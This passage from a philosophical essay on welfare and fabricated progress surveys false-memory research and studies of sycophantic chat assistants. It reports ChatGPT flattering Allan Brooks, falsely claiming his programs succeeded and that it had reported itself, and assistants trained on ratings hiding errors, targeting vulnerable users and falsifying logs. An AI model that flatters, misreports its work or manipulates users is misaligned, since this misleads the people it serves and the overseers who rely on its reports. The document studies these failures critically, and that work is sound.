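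Other results from the café show that stamps do little to speed up purchases without a real reward. On 949 completed ordinary cards, the time between purchases fell by about a fifth from the first interval to the last. Kivetz and colleagues also paid 42 customers to carry a card that they couldn't redeem for anything, and these customers slowed down as the card filled up. Customers who earned a free coffee and started a second card slowed down at first, then sped up as they approached the next free coffee.

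It is debatable whether the bonus stamps count as fabricated progress. The customer has no false belief about her past, because the two stamps really are on the card and nobody claims that she paid for them. She is misled only if having two of the twelve stamps makes her feel that she has made progress. She then does more than she otherwise would. In the example of the woman sliding down from 90, a false memory of improvement stopped her from doing anything about the slide. The café experiment suggests that false encouragement can also lead to effort, which sometimes leads to real progress. A teacher who tells a beginner that she has already finished the first two of twelve lessons may get her to finish all twelve.

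But the same method works for goals that do people little good. Members of the ordinary programme made real progress, as the café measured it, towards one free coffee, but Kivetz and colleagues estimate that to earn it they bought two more coffees a month than they would have without the programme.

### Whether a head start feels good

Felt progress raises the sum of momentary welfare only if it makes someone's moments better, and people who hurry towards a goal may be anxious rather than enjoying themselves. Kivetz and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier that people feel good when they progress faster than some standard they have in mind, and bad when they progress more slowly. If this is right, an optimizer could also make people feel better by lowering the standard without changing their progress.

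One of the questionnaires by Kivetz and colleagues comes close to testing how much people value progress they were given rather than earned. They asked 118 travellers at a train station to imagine losing a loyalty card from a pizza chain. Some imagined an empty card with eight spaces, some a ten-space card with two bonus stamps, and some a ten-space card with two stamps from pizzas they had bought. The travellers rated how sad, upset, disappointed and angry with themselves they would be, from 1 to 7. The average was 1.7 for both the empty card and the card with bonus stamps, and 2.1 for the card with earned stamps.

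In this small case, people seem to have valued earned progress more than given progress, even though both left them eight pizzas from the reward. This is weak support for the view that effort matters, because the travellers only imagined the loss, the difference was slight, and nobody minded much about any of the cards. They also knew which stamps they had earned, whereas the optimizer's victims wouldn't. If a machine made a traveller remember buying the two pizzas, she would presumably feel as good about having those stamps, and as bad about losing them, as if she had bought the pizzas.

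Conway and Ross's study leaves the same question open. Students who thought they had improved may have enjoyed thinking so, but ratings of skill and expectations about grades don't measure their welfare at the time. The experiment also didn't compare any pleasure they felt with that of students whom a course had actually helped.

### Memories supplied by other people

The students and the customers did much of the distorting of their memories themselves. Experiments on false memory are closer to what an optimizer would do, because somebody else chooses what the person will remember. *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) introduced the best-known method. Loftus and Pickrell collected true childhood stories from relatives of 24 participants and added a false one, in which the participant had been lost in a shopping mall as a small child. About a quarter of the participants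 came to remember it, fully or in part. *Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people and reported a rate of 35 per cent.

These figures depend on what counts as a memory. Scoboria and colleagues (2017) applied one coding scheme to 423 reports from eight such studies. They classified 30 per cent as false memories and found that another 23 per cent of participants accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The rate of false memories rose to 46 per cent when researchers used details from participants' own lives and asked them to imagine the event, but didn't show them a picture of it.

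Brewin and Andrews (2017), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, distinguish between believing that an event happened, seeming to recollect it, and being confident in the recollection. By their count, 47 per cent of participants in implantation studies have some experience of recollecting the false event, but only 15 per cent have what would probably rate as a full memory. They conclude that people are less susceptible to false memories than others have claimed.

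Estimates of how many people form false memories can differ widely even for the same experiment. Shaw and Porter (2015) reported in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* that 70 per cent of the students they told about an invented teenage crime came to remember committing it. Wade and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data using a stricter test, which separates false memories from false beliefs, and found a rate of 26 to 30 per cent.

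The distinction between remembering an event and only believing it happened should matter a great deal in court, when a witness testifies from memory. It may matter less for an optimizer, because someone who only believes that she overcame a difficult childhood can still be proud of it. If belief is enough for pride, the 23 per cent who accepted the event without remembering it matter too. But a vivid memory probably gives a person more to enjoy, and it is harder to talk her out of.

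False beliefs about the past can also change what people want. Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Asparagus, a Love Story*, gave people false feedback suggesting that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Those who came to believe this said that they liked asparagus more and were keener to eat it. The comparison involves only the people who accepted the suggestion, who may have been fonder of vegetables to begin with. Still, the result makes it plausible that someone who falsely remembers loving the violin would want to play one.

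### Chatbots and edited pictures

The implantation studies need interviewers and cooperative relatives. Software can do part of the interviewer's work, as Chan and colleagues found in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered a written survey with misleading questions, and others answered the same questions in conversation with a chatbot. One question referred to the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot. A chatbot running on a language model could agree with a wrong answer and elaborate on it.

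This chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as no interview, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on 36 per cent of the questions designed to mislead them. A week later, the people it had interviewed had as many false memories as before, and they were still more confident in them than people who had not been interviewed were in theirs.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested how pictures affect memory, also with 200 people. Participants saw a set of photographs and later either the same ones or versions altered by AI. Those who saw altered versions misremembered the originals more often. The effect was strongest when AI had also turned the altered pictures into short videos, which about doubled the number of false recollections.

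Both experiments used systems that are now well out of date. Newer ones write more fluently and make more convincing pictures, but the results are evidence about human memory as much as about the software, and human memory hasn't changed since 2024. A follow-up by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), clarifies the role of conversation. It gave 180 people an article to read, then either a summary of it or a chatbot to discuss it with. Some summaries and chatbots were accurate, and others included false details. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further.

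In all three experiments, people misremembered a video, a photograph or an article that they had seen once and had no stake in. Nobody formed a false belief about who they were or what they had achieved. The experimenters also designed the chatbots and pictures to mislead people. A chat assistant that tells a user how much progress she has made need not be designed to mislead her.

### How far this is from ten years of violin

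Nobody has tried to implant anything like Anna's career. In the closest experiments, researchers try to implant a memory of one childhood event, usually over several interviews and with a relative appearing to vouch for it, and they succeed with a minority of participants. If an optimizer had to implant ten separate events this way, with a 30 per cent chance each time, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about six in a million. This estimate is too low, because a woman who already remembers a violin teacher will more easily accept a memory of the audition the teacher prepared her for. But ten years contain far more than ten events, and the machine also had to remove Anna's memories of ten years at the bank, which the implantation studies don't attempt.

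These experiments therefore have no counterpart to the free and unlimited editing in the five-stage example. They support a more modest kind of fabrication, which Conway and Ross's students illustrate better than the people who falsely remembered being lost in a mall. The students had attended a course and done the exercises, so they only had to misremember how good they had been before, without inventing a teacher or an audition.

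An optimizer with ordinary powers could exploit this by enrolling someone in a pleasant course, letting her assume that it works, and asking her afterwards how she has changed. Nearly everything she remembered would be true, so her friends would have little to contradict. The method would work better for skills like studying or listening than for the violin. A student who can't play the page of Bach will find out as soon as she tries, but people rarely face so clear a test of how well they study or listen, and they judge their progress largely by how they remember starting out.

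## Chat assistants trained on approval that tell users they are making progress

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chat assistant ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the assistant flattered them whatever they wrote. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI unintentionally released a model that agreed with users and praised them too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

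OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

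Training can favor flattery even if nobody tells the model to flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If they carry more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher.

OpenAI tested the update by giving it to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage, and they seemed to like it. But this test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it was unlikely to catch a model that pleased people too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' response.

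This account comes from the company, which calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The company doesn't give the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi on 6 May 2025, after watching a video about it with his son. OpenAI had finished withdrawing the April update about a week earlier, so the conversation that followed was with the supposedly more balanced version.

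*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT developed. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He wondered whether numbers might change over time. After 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had put into words what the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper. Within days the idea had a name, chronoarithmics, and ChatGPT said it was worth patenting. Later it told him that the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and then that it had decoded a radio signal from space.

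Brooks, who had not finished high school, kept asking whether any of this was real. The New York Times obtained the whole transcript, and its report, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, counts more than 50 such requests. ChatGPT reassured him every time. When the programs it wrote to test the theory made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks didn't know enough about programming to notice. He wrote to security agencies and dozens of researchers, and almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious.

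He found out by asking another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to Milton, Gemini at first replied that if the theory worked, Brooks would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical case, and Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. Brooks then passed each chatbot's arguments to the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was false.

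Terence Tao, a mathematician who looked at the theory for the New York Times, thought it mixed up the technical and looser meanings of the same words. The newspaper also gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Gemini therefore probably helped more because it started fresh than because the companies' models differ.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's safety tools on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that Adler found ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 per cent. It is hard to know how unusual this was without the same figures for ordinary conversations. Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which it had no means of doing.

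A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use might have contributed. But his therapist told the newspaper that he wasn't psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic.

Brooks is in much the same position as the Anna who practises in earnest while a rich uncle pays the jury to applaud. His effort and his memories of some 300 hours of work were real, but he was wrong about what the work had achieved.

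But it isn't clear that the false progress made him better off in the moment. He felt like a genius and dreamed of building a levitation machine. He also skipped meals, cried, and looked through the curtains for a surveillance van after ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. A system that maximized his momentary welfare would probably not have told him that.

### When assistants agree too much

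In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often assistants flatter people and how ordinary users respond, neither of which Brooks's case can show. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the posters' side 51 per cent of the time on average.

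Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial ones do, and the others got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

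These quarrels were ambiguous, so we can't know from the experiment which group judged themselves correctly. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom most people had judged to be in the wrong, and a sycophantic reply shifted their ratings even more. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made no significant difference, which suggests that labeling replies as AI-generated wouldn't protect them.

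The participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the assistant again. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated these replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore reward the behaviour that distorts its users' judgment, unless another part of the training discourages it.

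Feeling in the right is different from feeling that one has improved. Steve Rathje and colleagues come closer to studying the second in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, talking to sycophantic chatbots about politics made people more certain of their views and led them to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

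People who come to think more highly of themselves can feel they have made progress even if they remember the past correctly. Conway and Ross's students felt they had improved because they misremembered where they started. A flattered student could correctly remember rating her skills at 5 and wrongly believe that they were now at 7. If she checked the record of her first rating, it would seem to confirm that she had improved.

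Neither Cheng nor Rathje tested this directly, because they didn't ask people how much they had improved. Researchers could test it by having people write an essay a week for two months with either a flattering or an honest assistant, then comparing the improvement the writers report with grades from examiners who don't know which assistant each writer used.

### Feeling faster without being told so

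People also misjudge their progress when nobody flatters them. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a randomized trial of 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, though with so few people the true figure could have been from 2 to 40 per cent. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut the time by about 20 per cent. The tools could produce this error without praising anyone. Perhaps waiting for a program to write code feels easier than writing it, and people mistake the ease for speed.

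METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI now reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for programmers who had taken part the first time (with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed people up, possibly by much more than these figures. A programmer who has believed all along that AI makes her 20 per cent faster may have gone from wrong to right without noticing any change.

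However, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the follow-up data an unreliable signal because of who took part and which tasks ended up in the study. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) explains that many programmers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it, even for an experiment. This is a serious problem for comparing felt progress with real progress, which requires people to sometimes work unaided.

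An exam can show how well students do without an assistant. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes. In a later exam without the assistant, they did 17 per cent worse than the book-and-notes group, but they didn't think they had learned less. Pupils whose assistant gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well as the book-and-notes group in the exam.

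The pupils were right to think that they had solved more practice problems, but they mistakenly treated what they could do with the assistant as a measure of what they could do alone. Making the assistant less flattering wouldn't have corrected that mistake, but having it give hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm to their learning.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

A system can earn good ratings through flattery, but also through behaviour that looks better than it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on ratings can favour such behaviour when the rater sees only part of what the system did.

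In their simplest example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software on a user's computer. First it installs the drivers, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also try to install CUDA with a command that hides any error messages. Users dislike having failures hidden from them, so suppose a hidden failure subtracts 10 points instead of 5.

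The user sees only a log, which always shows successful installations and open failures. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a user who sees such a log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure. She values what she sees at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 10), or −1. An open failure looks worse to her, at 1 − 5, or −4.

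| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to someone who sees the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |

The user would be best off if the assistant tried the installation openly. Training on her ratings teaches it to hide errors instead, because hiding them looks 1.5 points better to her. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The term applies when the assistant's behaviour makes people overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would and also gets better ratings, whether or not the assistant intends to deceive.

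Suspicion can help, because if the user thought a hidden failure more likely than not, hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them, and training would favour the open attempt. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only 20 per cent of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the user thinks a hidden failure is 60 per cent likely. Stopping is worth 1 but looks like −5 to her. An open attempt is worth −1 and looks like −1, so training favours a pointless open attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

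Their theorem is that whenever training on ratings misses the best behaviour, the behaviour it finds must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees, and that training finds whatever looks best to her. The proof is short, because how good something looks equals how good it is, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate:

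*apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate*

If the trained behaviour is worse than the best behaviour but looks better, people must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. In the example, hiding errors is worth 2.5 points less to the user than the open attempt, but she overestimates the result by 4. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes the same point, that worse behaviour can look best only if the error in its favour is large enough to offset the loss.

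A tutoring assistant trained on approval could also get higher ratings by not mentioning the exercises a pupil got wrong, because the pupil rates the conversation and can't see her own ability directly.

The theorem doesn't quite cover what happened to Brooks. Lang and colleagues assume that the user observes the world, not the system's reports about it. They set aside, as an additional problem, an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. ChatGPT did something similar when it told Brooks that its tests had succeeded. A system that can write the reports as well as hide errors presumably has more ways to look good.

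The result also depends on the user not knowing how the system behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average. Kőszegi's patients were in that position, which is why their doctor couldn't cheer them up on average. Most chat assistant users know much less about how the assistant behaves.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training process information about what the evaluator could see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, but in the fourth the assistant kept hiding errors. When an installation succeeds, the user can't tell from the log whether the assistant would have hidden any errors, so her ratings contain no information about how much she would mind that.

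### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later tested whether language models trained on ratings mislead people. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The models answered questions and wrote programs, and the usual imperfect reward taught them to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. Rewarding a model only for being correct made its answers more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because its explanations of correct answers weren't convincing. A company that judged these two methods by people's approval could easily choose the worse one.

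In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The average rating would hardly show this, since it would rise by only 0.1 if the vulnerable 2 per cent gave 10 instead of 5. Simulated users are simpler than people, so the experiment shows that such targeting can arise but not how common it is among real assistants.

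*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more general, formal explanation of sycophancy. It points out that earlier evidence was mostly observational and didn't establish whether the ratings, the training method or both were responsible. In its account, as summarized in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), training makes answers that endorse the user's view more common if they already tend to earn higher rewards. *Via Negativa* also claims that no amount of data about which answers people prefer can remove the problem. That seems too strong, since raters who can check the facts would sometimes prefer the answer that corrects them.

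Some evidence also suggests that training can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects to be rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 line of models from earlier and later in training. The researchers made some copies believe that the graders rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and made others believe the opposite. They then tested whether the models broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. The earlier version behaved much the same whatever it believed about the graders. The later version was far more dishonest when it believed the graders rewarded finishing the task, and broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed they rewarded honesty.

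None of this evidence measures how often the assistants people use in late 2026 flatter them. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models of its time, and o3 is also old by now. Companies have since worked on the problem. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to Milton, the company says further changes reduced improper responses to users in mental distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they held virtual funerals for it, which suggests that a company can lose some approval by making an assistant more honest.

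### Ratings are not welfare

These assistants learned from ratings, but nobody trained them to maximize people's welfare at each moment. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but it doesn't record the fear that keeps her awake that night. A competent optimizer of momentary welfare would have counted Brooks's fear in May and his misery when he learned the truth. If it had expected him to find out, it might have told him on the first evening that his idea was an old one.

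The assistants also changed what people believed without changing their stored memories. Chatbots did cause false recall in the experiments, but their designers had set them up to mislead. Brooks could remember what had happened accurately, and he had a transcript of more than 3,000 pages that other people could read. An optimizer that writes memories could have erased his memory of the unanswered emails and of the doubts they raised, which led him to consult Gemini.

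Asking people to rate a conversation later could make their ratings reflect their welfare better. After the April update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *RLHS* (2025) argues that people mispredict how a conversation will affect them, so it has them rate an assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences.

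Either method would probably have caught the advice Brooks received, because he eventually sued the company that gave it. Both would work less well for false progress that nobody discovers. METR's programmers still thought they had been faster after they finished their tasks. When Conway and Ross's students looked back on their course, they remembered it as having worked.

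## An optimizer that may count only real progress

An optimizer that counts only how people are doing at each moment would probably give credit for the false progress of METR's programmers and Conway and Ross's students. A truth condition removes that credit. The closest view in the philosophy of welfare is Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, on which being pleased that you climbed a mountain is worth more if you really climbed it. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2006) illustrates this with a pleasure of degree 10, which is worth 20 if what the person is pleased about is true and 10 if it is false.

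Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, discusses a rule of the same kind that discounts false pleasures:

*value of a pleasure = its intensity, if what the person enjoys is real; its intensity × n, if it isn't*

Here *n* is between 0 and 1, and much less than 1. A strict truth condition sets *n* at 0. A discount is much weaker, because an optimizer can offset it by making the false feeling more intense. If false pride counts for a tenth as much as real pride, the optimizer can offset the discount by making Anna ten times as proud of years of practice she never did.

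### Forgetting a decline still pays

The table applies the rule to the five-stage lives. In the rows after the first, the optimizer forges a memory of a worse past wherever this raises the score.

| | Uphill | Flat | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| True memories | 290 | 250 | 210 |
| Forged, with full credit for false relief | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Forged, with half credit | 305 | 300 | 300 |
| Forged, with no credit | 290 | 250 | 250 |

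If forged memories earn half credit, the uphill life leads by only 5 units. If they earn no credit, forging adds nothing to the uphill or flat life, but it still adds 40 units to the downhill one. Each true memory of a fall took away 10 units, and a forged memory displaces the true one even if it earns nothing itself. Erasing the true memory would work equally well. The truth condition therefore stops the optimizer from gaining credit for invented progress, but the optimizer can still gain by hiding real decline.

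No hedonist should extend the condition by subtracting the distress the person would feel if she remembered, because this would lower her score for a feeling she doesn't have. Dorsey can subtract the loss itself, because he thinks Simpson is worse off for his decline even if Simpson doesn't mind it.

Another way around the condition is to change what the pleasure is about. Berkovski describes someone who loves cheesecake, hates chicken, and enjoys what seems to be cheesecake but is made of chicken. The pleasure is false if it is in eating cheesecake, but if it is only in the taste, the person can't be wrong about it. Likewise, Anna's pride in her fabricated ten years of practice is false, but if she enjoys how warm and vivid her memories seem, her pleasure is about something real. An optimizer that can shift her enjoyment from the career to how the memories seem gets full credit without changing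 any fact about her past.

Berkovski also objects that a hedonist who adopts the rule is no longer a hedonist. If two equally intense pleasures are worth different amounts because of what happened in the world, something other than pleasure affects welfare. This seems right, but it is mainly a problem for people who want to call themselves hedonists. The bigger problem for an optimizer is that it can no longer calculate the score from feelings alone. In another of Berkovski's examples, a tennis fan is thrilled to shake Roger Federer's hand in 2008 and finds out in 2009 that it was a lookalike. Under the rule, the thrill was worth less than anyone thought at the time, however strong it felt.

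### When the measure has no answer

Bradley's main argument is that theories like Feldman's lead to a paradox. A man called Epimenides has one pain, worth −15, and one pleasure of degree 10, which he takes in the thought that his life is bad. If his life is bad, the pleasure is true and worth 20, so his life is good. If his life is good, the pleasure is false and worth 10, so his life is bad.

Progress can produce the same result. Suppose a woman's welfare was 15 yesterday, and her only pleasure today, again of degree 10, is in the thought that today is no better than yesterday. If she is right, the pleasure is worth 20, so today is better. If she is wrong, it is worth 10, so today is worse. Each case contradicts itself, so the optimizer can't give her day a score.

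Bradley considers several solutions to the paradox and argues that none fully succeeds. The paradox doesn't arise for most kinds of progress, though, because they aren't changes in welfare. Whether Anna can play the page of Bach doesn't depend on how much her pleasure in playing it is worth. The five-stage lives avoid the paradox for a similar reason, since people in that example compare the stages without their bonuses. A truth condition should therefore refer to skills, projects and circumstances, not to whether the person's welfare has increased.

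The condition also excludes real progress that the person doesn't enjoy. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, rejects theories that only adjust the value of enjoyment, because they imply that a life without pleasure or pain contains no welfare, however successful it is. Under such a theory, an optimizer would have no reason to help a depressed violinist improve unless she would enjoy it now or later. Sarch also rejects theories that imply a pleasant life without success contains no welfare, and he counts happiness and success as separate components of welfare. His view is more complicated than a truth condition, but it gives the violinist's progress some value in itself.

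### Making the beginning worse

An optimizer that may count only real improvement can still produce it by making a life start badly. A life with all five stages at 90 adds up to 450. Lowering the first stage to 10 removes 80 units and creates a real rise of 80 at the second stage. If people gain *k* units for each unit of rise they remember, this change increases the total only if *k* is greater than 1. At the rate of one half in the five-stage example, the total would fall to 410, so the optimizer would keep the first stage at 90.

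But that example lets each rise count only once, in the stage that follows it. People often remember a hard childhood for the rest of their lives. If they compared every later stage with the first, the same 80 units would count four times, and making the childhood worse would raise the life's score whenever *k* was greater than a quarter. With *k* at one half, the life would score 530. The optimizer would have a reason to give a child twenty miserable years so that she could be truly relieved for the next eighty.

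Fletcher uses cases like this to argue against the view that an uphill shape adds value to a life. In *Phone Call*, you are near the end of your life. The second half has gone very well, but an accident in middle age wiped out your memory of the first half. You pay someone to investigate your early years, and they call to tell you that those years were horrible, which they present as good news because it means your life went uphill. Fletcher thinks you had no reason to hope for this.

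The case is useful here because the amnesia removes the effects of memory. Until the phone rings, the woman has made real progress but doesn't feel it. Afterwards she could enjoy the thought of having come so far, and her enjoyment would satisfy a truth condition because the thought is true. But her progress required half a life of misery, so we can't tell from this case whether the uphill shape of her life had a little value.

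Fletcher's other two cases involve smaller sacrifices. In one, parents expecting a child leave Nice Town for Underwhelming Town to give the child a slightly worse start, though the child's adult life will be the same either way. In *Gap Years*, you do this to yourself by going home early from parties and reading slightly less enjoyable books while you are young. Both plans produce an uphill life, but they seem silly. Fletcher concludes that shape doesn't matter, because if it did, people would have some reason to do these things, and they have none.

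He means this to apply both to people who value life stories and to those who value the slope itself. They can partly answer that leaving parties early gives later success nothing to redeem. But an optimizer that counted earned success might still give Anna a worse teacher if she would learn to play anyway. This is sometimes a good idea, as when the Turkish pupils got hints instead of answers, but a teacher who only wastes Anna's time is more like Underwhelming Town.

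### Glasgow's limit on the value of shape

Glasgow, who thinks that gains are good and losses bad in themselves, has a different answer. Fletcher reports his suggestion that the value of a life's shape might always be less than the difference in welfare between its first and last moments. In the flat life with the worsened start, that difference is 80. On this view, spoiling the childhood removes 80 in welfare and adds less than 80 in value from the life's shape, so *k* must be less than 1.

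Fletcher accepts that this is coherent but finds it ad hoc. He thinks it would be a striking coincidence if every loss of momentary welfare, however small, outweighed the value of shape, and it would then be tempting to conclude that shape never mattered.

This makes Glasgow's limit sound stricter than it is. Suppose the shape of a life is worth nine-tenths of the difference between its first and last stages. The uphill life, which rises from 10 to 90, then gets 72 units for its shape, for a total of 322. A flat life at 60 totals only 300, even though its stages add up to 50 units more. Shape can therefore outweigh a substantial loss when two lives differ in other ways, but not when someone lowers only the start of a life, because the rise then grows by the same amount as the loss, and shape is worth only nine-tenths of that increase.

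Fletcher's better point is that we seem not to have even an outweighed reason. Nobody leaving a party thinks that making next year look better by comparison is a reason to go early. People do save the best part of a meal for last, but that only moves a pleasure, whereas *Gap Years* destroys one. The limit keeps people from acting on the reason but doesn't explain why they don't notice having it.

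Glasgow's limit also can't protect the child from an optimizer that relies on the memory reply, because it restricts only how much a theory of welfare may award for shape. The relief a woman feels when she thinks of her childhood is part of her momentary welfare, and how much she feels depends on her psychology. If she thinks of that childhood every day, the relief may add up to more than 80 units whatever the theory awards for shape. The optimizer could also raise *k* directly by making her more inclined to feel relieved.

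### Giving the end of life more weight

Fletcher proposes that people's welfare at the end of their lives matters more than their welfare at any other time. This explains why Velleman's first life seems better, since it ends better. It also fits the lives of children who die very young. Fletcher thinks it is better if even these lives improve, though they are too short for projects to succeed or for hardships to lead to something good.

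Fletcher also offers some direct evidence. If you have one dose of painkiller for two strangers in equal agony, and you know that one is about to die while the other is in the middle of life, he thinks you have some extra reason to help the dying stranger. Similarly, he would rather take his dog to a vet who gives painful vaccinations and painless euthanasia than to one who does the reverse.

If the last stage of the five-stage lives counts double, the uphill life scores 340, the flat one 300 and the downhill one 260. Lowering the first stage gains nothing, because the last stage counts the same whatever came before it. An optimizer that uses this measure therefore has no incentive to make the children in Underwhelming Town worse off.

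Older people are less safe. The downhill life scores 260 if lived in full, but 270 if it stops after the fourth stage, because it then ends at 30 instead of 10. The optimizer would therefore have a reason to cut off the last stage, even though it was worth living. Twenty years is far longer than the ending Fletcher has in mind, which he thinks may be as short as a person's last hours. But he accepts that it can be better to die sooner at a higher level than to live on at a lower one that is still positive, as when someone dies fully aware instead of lasting a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure. That is easier to accept as a judgment about one's own death than as an instruction to a system that decides for other people.

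The weight on endings doesn't depend on whether the person's beliefs are true, either. A false memory of a splendid career could make someone's last hours very happy, and they would have little time to discover that it was false. An optimizer that used Fletcher's measure without a truth condition would therefore have the most reason to deceive people when they were dying.

### Learning the same thing twice

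A system that can edit memories could also create real progress by erasing what someone has learned so that they learn it again. Suppose Anna's playing goes from 0 to 100 points in her first ten years and improves by 2 points a year after that. After forty years, she has gained 160 points. If the optimizer instead erases her skill and her memories of learning it at the end of each of the first three decades, she gains 100 points four times, for a total of 400. She really practises and improves each time, so her pride in having learned to play is well founded, even though she falsely believes that this is her first attempt.

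Subtracting losses solves this problem. The three erasures subtract 300 points, so relearning leaves a net gain of 100, compared with 160 for leaving her alone. But if arthritis takes away all her skill at eighty, the same rule values her violin career at zero. The optimizer could instead count only progress beyond the highest level she has reached. But under that rule, someone who relearns to walk after a stroke has achieved nothing, even though doing so is extremely hard.

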